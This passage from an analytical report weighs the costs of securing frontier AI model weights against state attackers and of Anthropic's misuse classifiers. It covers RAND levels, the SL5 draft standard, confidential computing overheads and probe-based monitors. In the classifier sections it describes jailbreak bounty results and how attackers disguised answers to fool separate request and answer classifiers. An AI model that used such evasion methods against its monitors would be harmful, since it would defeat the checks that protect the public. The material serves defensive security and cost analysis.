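The staffing figures are the closest thing in the study to a cost estimate. SL3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. The 5% figure matches the bottom of the range that Anthropic forecast for ASL-3. SL4 requires about 100 people, but it also includes everything in SL3, which already requires 100 at a company with 2,000 employees. A larger company would mainly need different security staff for SL4, including at least ten with first-hand experience of attacks by capable states. The added burden would then fall less on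 the security payroll than on hardware and on other employees' work, and the time those employees lose is harder to measure.

RAND considered SL5 impossible because it thought nobody could yet use off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. This claim is narrower than the sentence people quote.

Much of the difficulty came from serving customers, so part of what RAND called impossible was achieving SL5 while running an online business. RAND would keep the weights on a completely isolated network during training and much of the research. But customers need a connection, and RAND knew of no device that could run a model for them while meeting SL5. A developer that kept its model offline would avoid that problem but would still need exceptionally trustworthy hardware and software, one of the areas where RAND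 expected companies to rely on the national security community.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Either extreme would make the most expensive safeguards pointless. If SL3 already stops everyone, moving to SL4 adds nothing, and if nothing hinders a top-priority operation, SL5 adds nothing against the attackers it is meant for. In both cases, the extra safeguard's Δp in the inequality from the first section is close to zero, so cost hardly matters and becomes decisive only between these extremes.

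Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, thought it did. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he said known attacks clearly disproved the claim that standard industry practice was enough. SL3 requires more than standard practice, so this does not quite refute the experts who favoured it. He thought the pessimists overstated their case slightly, since states had sometimes wanted particular information and failed to get it. Between the extremes he saw "huge uncertainty" about what a company would need and whether it could put that in place while still running an organisation.

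Secrecy probably explains some of the disagreement. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. People with access to classified information may have good reasons for their views that they cannot share. More interviews may not resolve the disagreement, but realistic test attacks on well-defended systems might.

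The most controversial measures in SL4 and SL5 were those that experts expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Experts disagreed about how much harm these measures would do and whether companies needed them at all. For example, some insisted that the number of employees with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

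Nevo used a calculation to defend steeply reducing the number of people with access to the weights. Suppose a chief executive is 98% confident that each of 50 employees would never steal them. The chance that none would is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a leak. He told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access even at the companies he thought took security most seriously.

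The calculation treats the employees as independent, and the 2% risk per person is an illustration, not a measurement. If the risk were one in 10,000, the total risk from the same 50 people would be only about 0.5%. The argument for a disruptive cut therefore depends heavily on the risk per person, which nobody knows.

Nevo accepted that companies had good reasons to give hundreds of people access to the weights, and proposed limiting what those people could do with them. Staff could run only approved programs on the weights, run their own programs with a strict limit on the output, or work in a sealed room that no data could leave. RAND thought these restrictions could greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

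Egress limits provoked what RAND called a "heated debate". Supporters thought they were extremely useful and need not significantly restrict legitimate work, while critics thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Nevo's account suggests that the disruption depends partly on researchers' tools. A researcher who wants a chart from a secure server could receive a large image, or receive only the underlying data and draw the chart on their own computer. The company would have to build new tools for the second option, but the limit would then interfere much less with daily work. Anthropic has used egress limits for ASL-3, so experience can now replace some of the speculation.

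The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, an SL4 measure, was the right next step for protecting weights. RAND considered it feasible in the near term, though not ready for production in mid-2024. Nevo expected the running costs to be fairly small once the infrastructure existed, but warned that confidential computing would not stop some attackers, including those with prolonged physical access to the chips.

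### SL4 and SL5 are different claims

Anthropic quoted RAND on SL5 but recommended roughly SL4, so the quotation cannot explain why a company could not meet the recommended standard. A reader could easily get the impression that RAND had found SL4 impossible, though Anthropic did not say so.

RAND did not, however, think that a company could simply buy SL4 in 2024. It required confidential computing only "when available", and identified a particularly large gap in checking network cards and AI chips. It also suspected that standard cloud services could not meet its requirements for storing weights. These obstacles suggest that SL4 would take time and money, but they don't show that it is impossible for a private company.

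The quotation would be more relevant if Anthropic's recommendation were too weak for its purpose. For models that can automate research, Anthropic wants protection even against thieves backed by top-tier states, but SL4 is not designed to stop a state's top-priority operations. A government might well give such a model top priority, and SL4 would then be inadequate. Karnofsky applied the quotation more precisely, to a case where the best-resourced states make the weights a top target.

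RAND also chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect than other secrets. An employee can carry a model's design out in their head, but not terabytes of numbers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted in their 2026 follow-up on research know-how that people can pass on some valuable insights in a brief conversation. A developer might therefore be able to protect its weights from a state but still lose some of the methods behind them. To use those methods, the state would have to train its own model, so protecting the weights would still deny it a large saving.

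### Whom the experts worked for

Eighteen of the 32 interviewees worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. RAND thanked Karnofsky for contributing to editing, reviewing or strategic thinking, but not among the experts it thanked for their insights. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, after the study came out and before he led the policy rewrite.

These connections do not show that AI companies shaped the findings. The companies' staff know best how a restriction would affect research, and RAND would have struggled to study the question without them. Staff interests also vary, since a head of security may gain money and authority from a demanding standard while a researcher may want to keep unrestricted access. Nevo recalled that some interviewees complained about the idea of letting only approved programs access the weights.

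Security companies have the opposite interest, because stricter standards could bring them business. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the study, is chief executive of such a company, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of the study. People who have worked for developers can also be critical of them. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team argued that the companies were falling short, but that the problem could be solved with effort.

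RAND's findings are not fully independent of what developers say, because more than half of the interviewees had worked in the developers' own industry. This matters when a developer cites RAND on feasibility. RAND did not report whether company staff expected higher costs than the government experts did, or how many interviewees shared its judgement about SL5. It cautioned that not every expert supported every conclusion.

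### Estimates since 2024

Later work still puts SL5 years away, but treats it more as something to be built than as impossible. Nevo's essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which cites material from 2025, proposed a US government programme lasting two to three years. It would begin with small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them, followed by full-scale SL5 data centres. Nevo thought the full-scale centres would need "tens of billions" in funding and would be unlikely without government support. He did not separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centres, so the figure does not show how much more a developer would pay for SL5.

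Nevo agreed with Anthropic that a company investing heavily in security on its own would be at a disadvantage. He added that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign government planted a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. A developer that counts only its own losses therefore uses a smaller H than society would, and may reject safeguards that are worth their cost to the public. Nevo wanted the government to help develop the tools now and decide later whether to deploy them. He argued that this preparation would not in itself slow AI progress.

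A task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has adopted a similar plan. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group aims to let developers activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, and expects SL5 to arrive too late if the industry continues on its present path. One of the task force's leaders said in the talk *Security* that the goal was to have the option ready within three years. The speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4, but noted that developers do not publish this information.

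By May 2026 there was also a draft specification, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It focused on measures that developers must plan years in advance, and called for data centre standards designed to preserve productivity. A specification makes SL5 easier to price and build, but does not prove that the result would withstand an attack by a state. The draft kept RAND's cautious wording that such a system "could plausibly" do so.

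Broader reviews are consistent with these timescales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranked protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

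Much of this later work builds on RAND's study, and some of it comes from people working to bring about SL5. They have reason to present it as urgent and achievable, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a survey of independent experts would be. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, but they asked about the opportunities and risks of using advanced AI in fields such as defence and intelligence. The estimates from Nevo and the task force are also for SL5, whereas Anthropic and Google recommend SL4 for models that can automate AI research.

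## What the technical requirements would cost to build and run

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard (Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) is the most detailed public description of what it would take to keep out a top state attacker. It gives no prices, but it describes the buildings, chips, networks and working rules in enough detail to show whether each requirement would affect the company's budget, its schedule, its researchers' speed or its products.

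The technical requirements assume an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. About 100 people contributed to the technical work, including security engineers from leading AI developers. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but the task force cautions that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

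The task force wants SL5 to be available as an option by 2028 or 2029, with activation taking at most six months. The version 0.1 draft covers only the preparations that take the longest. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security US government standards, so a cost estimate based on the draft alone would be too low.

Under this plan, a company would pay early for a suitable building and for chips with the right features, whether or not it ever used them at SL5. It would move its researchers onto an isolated network and take its best model off the market only if it activated SL5. The complaint that SL5 would cripple research is therefore an argument against activating it, and has little bearing on whether to prepare. Preparing is still a financial risk, because a company that never activates SL5 gets little back for its shielded building.

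### An isolated network without customers

Under the draft, a company would develop, train and use its protected models on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to outside networks. The network could include several data centres and offices joined by encrypted lines. Each line would have two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic.

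Inside this network, the weights would be kept in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Any work that needs direct access to the weights would happen there, including training, running the model and studying its internal workings. Only code that the company had tested and cryptographically signed could run in an enclave. The signature would let a chip check that nobody had changed the code since the company approved it.

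Such a network rules out an ordinary public product, a problem RAND had already encountered in 2024. The task force accepts this because it has in mind a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. It expects such a developer to get more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it. If so, losing the public product would matter less to that developer than to one today.

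The company would decide for itself which models were dangerous enough to need SL5, and could still sell the others from ordinary data centres. It would lose the extra revenue that its best model would have earned over the best one it could still sell. That loss might be modest if the two models were similar, but customers could leave if a competitor were selling something as good as the protected model. The loss therefore depends on what competitors do, and Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate it.

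RAND's SL4 does not require this much isolation, so a developer at SL4 could keep selling its best model. The argument that protection against states would destroy an AI company's business is therefore about SL5.

### How much an egress limit costs depends on the number of customers

The draft calls for a hardware-enforced egress limit on every weight enclave, so that an intruder who had taken over the software still could not raise the limit. This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs to send out of the enclave, and the draft requires other controls where they are not. The task force has not yet chosen any thresholds.

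Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (TB) and that its enclave can release 10 gigabytes (GB) a day. A thief who captured the whole allowance would need

T = W ÷ L = 2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 200 days

where T is the time to copy the weights, W is their size and L is the daily limit. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need only 50 days. Legitimate traffic would slow the thief down, because it uses up part of the allowance.

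10 GB a day is generous for researchers if they mostly need text. At six bytes a word, that is about 1.7 billion words, or 1.7 million for each of 1,000 employees. Some research, such as recording a model's internal activity in detail, produces far more data. Researchers would have to analyse those recordings inside the enclave and take out only the results.

A mass product, however, needs many copies of the model running at once. If each copy sits in its own enclave with its own allowance, a thief who controls n enclaves can take a different piece of the weights from each. The time needed to steal all the weights then falls to W ÷ (n × L), or 4.8 hours with 1,000 enclaves.

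Lowering each enclave's limit does not solve this, because the answers still have to reach customers. Suppose 100 million people each receive 20 kilobytes of text a day, or about 3,300 words. Together they receive 2 TB a day, the same size as the model's weights. The enclaves' combined limit must therefore be at least one full copy of the weights per day, no matter how the company divides the traffic among them.

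| Use | Enclaves at 10 GB a day | Combined daily allowance | Time to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | 1 | 10 GB | 200 days |
| A few large corporate customers | 20 | 200 GB | 10 days |
| 100 million users | 200 | 2 TB | 1 day |
| 500 million users | 1,000 | 10 TB | 4.8 hours |

These times assume that the thief has broken into every enclave and can disguise the weights as ordinary answers. Breaking into every enclave is harder than breaking into one, but perhaps not much harder, since the enclaves would probably run the same software and share its flaws. A company with many customers would have to rely more on detecting the theft, and an egress limit is most valuable when detection has failed. Anthropic already uses egress limits under ASL-3 while serving the public, but the attackers SL5 is meant to stop are outside ASL-3's scope.

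The draft suggests several ways to save bandwidth. A company could remove the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or combine many results into one. The protected model could also write only the outline of an experiment and leave weaker models outside the enclave to run it. These measures would help internal research more than a product, because customers pay for the full answer.

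### What would slow researchers down

The ban on interactive coding inside the enclaves would probably cause the most daily frustration. Researchers often type a command, look at the result and immediately try something else. Under the draft, they would have to write the code, test it and get it signed before running it on the weights. This would be most frustrating when they were exploring an unfamiliar problem and did not yet know what they wanted to run.

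Thiergart and colleagues tried to limit this burden to work that involves the weights. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers could run code that nobody had fully reviewed, as long as it stayed in a restricted environment, and AI models could design and run experiments. How much research would slow down therefore depends on how much of it needs direct access to the weights and how quickly the company can approve code. A developer could measure the slowdown before building anything by having one team follow the rules for a few months and comparing its output with that of similar teams.

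Training data, software and documents from outside would also arrive more slowly, because they would wait in a separate staging area while automated tools checked them for content designed to corrupt or manipulate an AI model. People would then review what the tools had flagged, or a sample of it. The task force considers reliable detection an unsolved research problem, and is unsure whether anyone will solve it. Until someone does, screening would cause delays and still leave a company exposed to the most skilled attackers.

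The open question with the most money at stake is whether a company could still train one model across several sites. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and the draft bans direct network connections between enclaves. Staff would have to use encrypted drives to carry any data above the egress limit. But chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates, and a single 2 TB update would use 200 days of the allowance in the earlier example. The task force says such training may be infeasible. It suggests one speculative alternative for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The sites would work separately and exchange drives once a day to combine their updates.

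This restriction would cost little for a developer that can fit its largest training run on one site. For a developer that needs the power supply of several sites, it could limit the size of the model or add months to the training, which might outweigh every other cost in the draft. The task force included the restriction because it does not know whether long-distance connections can withstand attacks by a top state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If engineers could show that the connections can, the task force might drop the restriction. Otherwise, a developer that needs several sites would have to choose between SL5 and the largest training runs.

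### Buildings and staff

The draft bases its building rules on those for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Where protected material lies in the open, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

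Both the rooms and the equipment need shielding, because computers give off radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The draft calls for racks around the most sensitive machines that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power. It leaves open whether a lower standard would do, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. These choices could change the price considerably. The task force warns that companies cannot add such features to a finished site at short notice, so the choices have to come early.

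Designers cannot rely on existing data centre standards alone. According to *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, standards outside classified settings rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals. Ordinary monitoring tools may also be unable to handle the volume of data that AI systems move. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun to work on the problem, with a draft study of the threats and the gaps in protection, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), that was open for comment until September.

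FAI also notes that investigating suspected break-ins adds to running costs. A company may have to stop expensive machines to investigate, and it loses the computing time even if the alarm was false. More sensitive monitoring catches more intruders but also interrupts more work.

Staff costs go well beyond guards' wages. The draft sorts employees into five access levels. Only people at the top level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. A technician below the top level would need an escort while replacing a broken part. In a data centre with many thousands of chips, where parts fail regularly, this would add to the cost of routine maintenance.

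Employees would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company would screen them again every 13 to 18 months. For the higher levels, it would also interview them and their references. People in these jobs would have to report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and, at the top level, accept restrictions after they leave. Some researchers would probably refuse and take a job with a competitor that asked for less. The draft leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard and how far California and Illinois law would allow a company to monitor its staff.

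More money might not make this screening good enough, because private companies cannot see the records that governments use. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be adequate against a top state. If it cannot, companies would need classified contracts, shared information or new laws. This supports the claim that a company cannot reach SL5 alone, for a reason other than cost or competition.

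### Confidential computing

AI developers run their models on accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations. The draft calls for these chips to protect the model's weights even from the computer that controls the chips. Each chip would protect its own memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering.

Current chips have some of the required features, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and check code, and Nvidia does not claim that their protection withstands physical attacks. Chip makers have to include the missing features before they finalise a design, so developers must request them years ahead. The task force does not know whether suitable chips will arrive in time. For most developers the main burden is delay, which they cannot remove by spending more at the last minute.

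It is easier to establish how much confidential computing slows down today's chips, because researchers have measured it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most thorough measurements. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on the same machine, with eight Nvidia B200 chips, first with the protection on and then with it off. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from showing a small slowdown, but they also published the conditions under which the slowdown was large.

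*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from the Mozilla-owned company Anonym, tested two smaller models on a single chip of the previous generation. It reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the slower speed. As percentages of normal speed, which the table below uses, the losses are about 15% and 17%.

| Work | Chips | Cost of the protection | Source |
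|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, well-configured software | One to eight B200s | About 1–3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests with short answers | Eight B200s | About 14% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, unmodified software | One B200 | 34–39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, two smaller models | One H100 | 15–17% less output | Wang and colleagues |
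| Training | Eight B200s | About 10–13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |

The range is wide because the protection slows communication but hardly affects the chips' calculations. Each instruction from the host computer to a chip takes about 12 microseconds longer, and encryption reduces the speed of traffic between chips by roughly 10–18%. With unmodified software, the chip also has to wait while each new piece of text travels back to the host. Asad and Grunseid changed the software so that the chip could keep working during that time, which removed nearly all of the loss on a single chip.

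A company that lost 39% of its output would need about 64% more chips to serve the same customers, while one that lost 3% would need about 3% more. Most of that difference comes from software that engineers can fix once and reuse on every machine, so a company that tests confidential computing with its existing software may greatly overestimate the long-term cost. Wang and colleagues advise operators to start with 15–25% spare capacity, then run their own tests. That margin is sensible for a first installation but probably too pessimistic for a large developer with engineers available to improve the software.

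The slowdown in training is harder to remove, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, and all of that traffic needs encryption. Training usually takes 10–13% longer, though it took 24% longer in one test with lower-precision numbers. If the usual figure held at full scale, a 100-day training run would take 110 to 113 days.

The figure for training may not hold for the largest models, because developers train those on thousands of machines and Asad and Grunseid tested only one. They explain that several machines could perform worse because the protection stops network cards from reading a chip's memory directly, so data must take a slower route through the host processors. A newer technical standard should eventually restore direct access, but the equipment they tested did not support it. The figure is therefore best read as a minimum for current hardware.

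Neither team tested whether the protection would stop an attacker, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks that a computer starts only approved software. The results are most relevant to SL4, which calls for confidential computing but still lets the developer offer a product. They suggest that a well-prepared developer could serve customers using confidential computing without much loss. They do not show what SL5 would cost, because the chips it requires may behave differently.

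### Protecting research methods costs more than protecting weights

Some of the harshest measures in this debate are meant mainly to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper, rather than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND studied what that protection would take. They consulted 20 experts through a May 2025 workshop, which half attended in person, and followed up with interviews. Their five levels of protection follow RAND's scale for weights.

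Better methods are valuable to a state because they reduce the number of chips it needs. RAND cites an estimate that improvements in methods have had about the same effect as tripling the available computing power every year. On that estimate, a country whose methods were a year out of date would need about three times as much computing power to match the leader. But an egress limit does almost nothing to protect methods, because people can pass them on in conversation, so a company has to restrict people instead.

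At level 4, a company would confine work on sensitive methods to isolated networks and ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. It would shield rooms against radio signals and eavesdropping, and screen people as they left. Staff could work remotely only from approved places. They would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. The company would also require them to take holidays, partly because a colleague who fills in may notice something suspicious.

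Level 5 goes further by banning remote work on protected methods, and some staff might live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive projects, even though researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The company would make no exceptions, even when systems failed or urgent work was waiting.

A developer does not have to accept all this to protect its weights. RAND says a company could reasonably choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods, where the measures are ordinary good practice and interfere little with work. The objection that state-level security would take away researchers' freedom to travel or talk to colleagues therefore applies mainly to protecting methods. The SL5 draft blurs this distinction, since it lists research and software among the things to protect, but it lets a company choose lighter building rules if its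 main concern is the theft of weights and encryption keys.

The experts disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies thought they were essential against states. The intelligence experts may again have been relying on secret evidence, but they are also used to organisations that can put secrecy ahead of speed.

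Experts who wanted strong security and experts who stressed the lost productivity generally agreed that strong security was needed and that it would greatly reduce productivity. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth that loss. In the first section's inequality, the dispute was mostly about H, the harm that a theft would cause. Better engineering would not settle it unless the measures reduced productivity so little that nobody needed to estimate the harm.

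### AI is making secure software cheaper

Costs may be falling fastest in software. Engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program has a property such as never reading memory it should not, whereas testing can only show that the program worked on the inputs somebody tried. RAND includes verified encryption software in its level 4 for methods and verified systems software in level 5, and Nevo wanted the US government to fund a verification programme specifically for advanced AI systems.

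Until recently, few companies could afford formal software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that many programs share. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and fixed some of them before completing the proofs.

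*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that average nearly 1.5 million lines per library. That is far more than anyone could read, but a computer can check every step. A company can therefore rely on such a proof without trusting the AI model that wrote it, which is useful if the company fears that an attacker has tampered with the model.

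The draft standard would minimize the software in weight enclaves, which would make verifying all of it more realistic. If AI can do most of the verification, a company might need fewer specialists and could approve new code faster, reducing delays for researchers. Cheap proofs would also weaken RAND's 2024 argument for infeasibility, which rested partly on the weakness of off-the-shelf products.

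The savings have limits. Anthropic's proofs show, for example, that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The seL4 project proved much more, that the software does what its specification requires, so the amounts of work are not directly comparable. Anthropic proved its results for RISC-V processors, while the machine that Asad and Grunseid tested had an Intel processor. A program without memory errors can still send the weights to the wrong place if its instructions allow it.

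Proofs also don't protect against a bribed employee or a chip altered in the factory. If software becomes harder to attack, states will probably put more effort into people and hardware, where AI has done less to lower the cost of defence. Attackers benefit from AI too. Anthropic notes that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software, so a company that does not adopt the new methods may become less secure.

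### The missing price

Neither the SL5 draft nor RAND's 2026 report estimates the cost of its measures. The remaining estimate is Nevo's "tens of billions" for full-scale SL5 facilities, which the US government would own and run together with private companies.

The largest AI data centres cost tens of billions of dollars to build and equip even without such protection. Nevo's figure does not separate out security, so it is consistent with security adding only a few per cent to the price or doubling it. These sources give no total for SL4.

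The measured overheads allow a rough estimate of one cost, the computing power lost to confidential computing. Suppose a data centre costs $40 billion, of which $25 billion pays for chips. If confidential computing made training take 12% longer, those chips would do as much work as about $22.3 billion worth of unprotected ones. The company would lose the equivalent of $2.7 billion, or about 7% of the cost of the site. At a 3% loss, as in well-configured systems that serve customers, it would lose about $750 million. These are large sums, but a company that can afford the data centre could probably afford them. The estimate leaves out the shielded building, the vetting, the slower research and any lost sales.

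Builders could produce a better estimate before anyone finishes an SL5 data centre by pricing the same site with and without the shielding, access controls and separate enclaves. Nevo has proposed a similar exercise, a government feasibility study that would set out detailed construction requirements and check whether existing facilities could be converted. The small pilot facilities he wants to build first would also let developers measure for the first time what it costs to run models under such rules.

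## Measured costs of safeguards already in use

No one has built an SL5 facility yet, so the nearest measurements come from safeguards that already protect commercial models. Anthropic has published figures for the ASL-3 measures it activated in May 2025 and for several generations of classifiers that block dangerous answers.

### What ASL-3 took

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before determining whether the model needed them. It had published its plans in October 2024, so the work took at least seven months. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the work included more than 100 new security controls. Many were standard at security-conscious companies, such as letting only approved software run on employees' laptops. Others changed how engineers worked, by requiring extra reviewers for some code changes and cryptographic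 signatures for changes to sensitive code. Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes and said that these rules did not significantly slow its engineers.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had forecast. Some of them would have protected the company's cloud systems and customer data anyway, so ASL-3 added less than 5.2%. The figure leaves out the time other employees spent on reviews and approvals.

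Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. The limits had already forced the company to trace how data left its systems, which made intruders easier to detect. Anthropic expected to lower the limits "over time" until it was very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. So the experts who told RAND that egress limits would severely harm research could still be right about strict limits.

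Karnofsky thought that even without egress limits, Anthropic probably met the less demanding reading of ASL-3, which does not require protection against sophisticated insiders. If he is right, the limits were partly an early investment in stronger security. Anthropic described them as a step towards keeping its weights on isolated networks, which it said might eventually be necessary. The limits are one of the few ASL-3 expenses that would carry over directly to a defence against states.

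Anthropic had also put off some of the work. In May 2025 it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls, and its classifiers covered only biological weapons. Its remark about "reasonable costs" came nine months later, so it presumably covers some of the improvements made since May, but the company gave no figure.

Headcount also leaves out much of the work across departments that Karnofsky described on the misuse side. The company has to repeat some of that work whenever the classifiers or the product change, so the expense is ongoing. He also worried that egress limits drew people away from ordinary security work, which would not appear in a budget either.

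Part of the running cost is making sure the safeguards are switched on everywhere, which Anthropic did not always do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological requests. Anthropic closed the route in April 2026, the same day it learned of the problem, and nobody took any weights. A state could search for such gaps, for example by recruiting a contractor, so a company defending against states would have to spend more to find them first.

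### The first classifiers

Anthropic's researchers have documented the computing cost of misuse safeguards in more detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers. One reads the customer's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any point. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution, and had an AI model generate training examples from it. They could cover a new danger by editing the list and retraining the classifiers.

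The first test used a prototype that put robustness ahead of cost. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product almost unusable.

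Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version with smaller classifiers and a list limited to chemical weapons. It added a moderate 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. In automated tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to less than 5%. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on a different system.

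Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same research, describes a week in which the company invited the public to attack its classifiers for chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. The classifiers held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, a small sum for a government. However, unlike a real attacker, participants had an automatic grader that told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and they faced classifiers that Anthropic did not update during the week.

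### How the computing cost fell

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported a system that needed much less compute. Its starting point was a weakness in the original design, which judged requests and answers separately. Attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless without the request. A single classifier that read both together was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the original pair.

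The researchers split the work into two stages to reduce the cost. A cheap classifier checked everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a better one. This change, newer models and more efficient software together made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier. The updated version of the better classifier was three times cheaper by itself, so much of the saving came from ordinary engineering.

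The final version replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already calculates while it writes. For each token, the probe computes

z = w · a + b

where a is the list of the model's internal values at that point, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and a higher z means that the text looks more dangerous. The system averages z over recent tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a mid-sized model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches this stage.

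The researchers compared four systems. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got a system to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| Single classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
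| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the original classifiers' cost. If those classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the new system would add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. Anthropic gives a similar figure, roughly 1%, for traffic to Claude Opus 4. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running a model, the cost of the classifiers would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

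In the newer comparison, the final system refused 0.05% of traffic and the original design refused 0.073%, a fall of about a third. Anthropic reports an 87% fall in its summary because it starts from 0.38%, the statistically uncertain figure from 2025. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over 1,736 hours and found one serious jailbreak, which was not universal. At the original system's rate, that many attempts would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The final system is probably more robust, but one jailbreak is too few to show by how much. A reward programme can also miss universal jailbreaks. Nobody in the programme found one for the two-stage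 system without a probe, but expert testers outside it did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its first stage picks out conversations about sensitive subjects such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak. The paper does not report the cost of OpenAI's system, but it should save money in the same way, because the expensive classifier runs on only part of the traffic.

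### What a low refusal rate can hide

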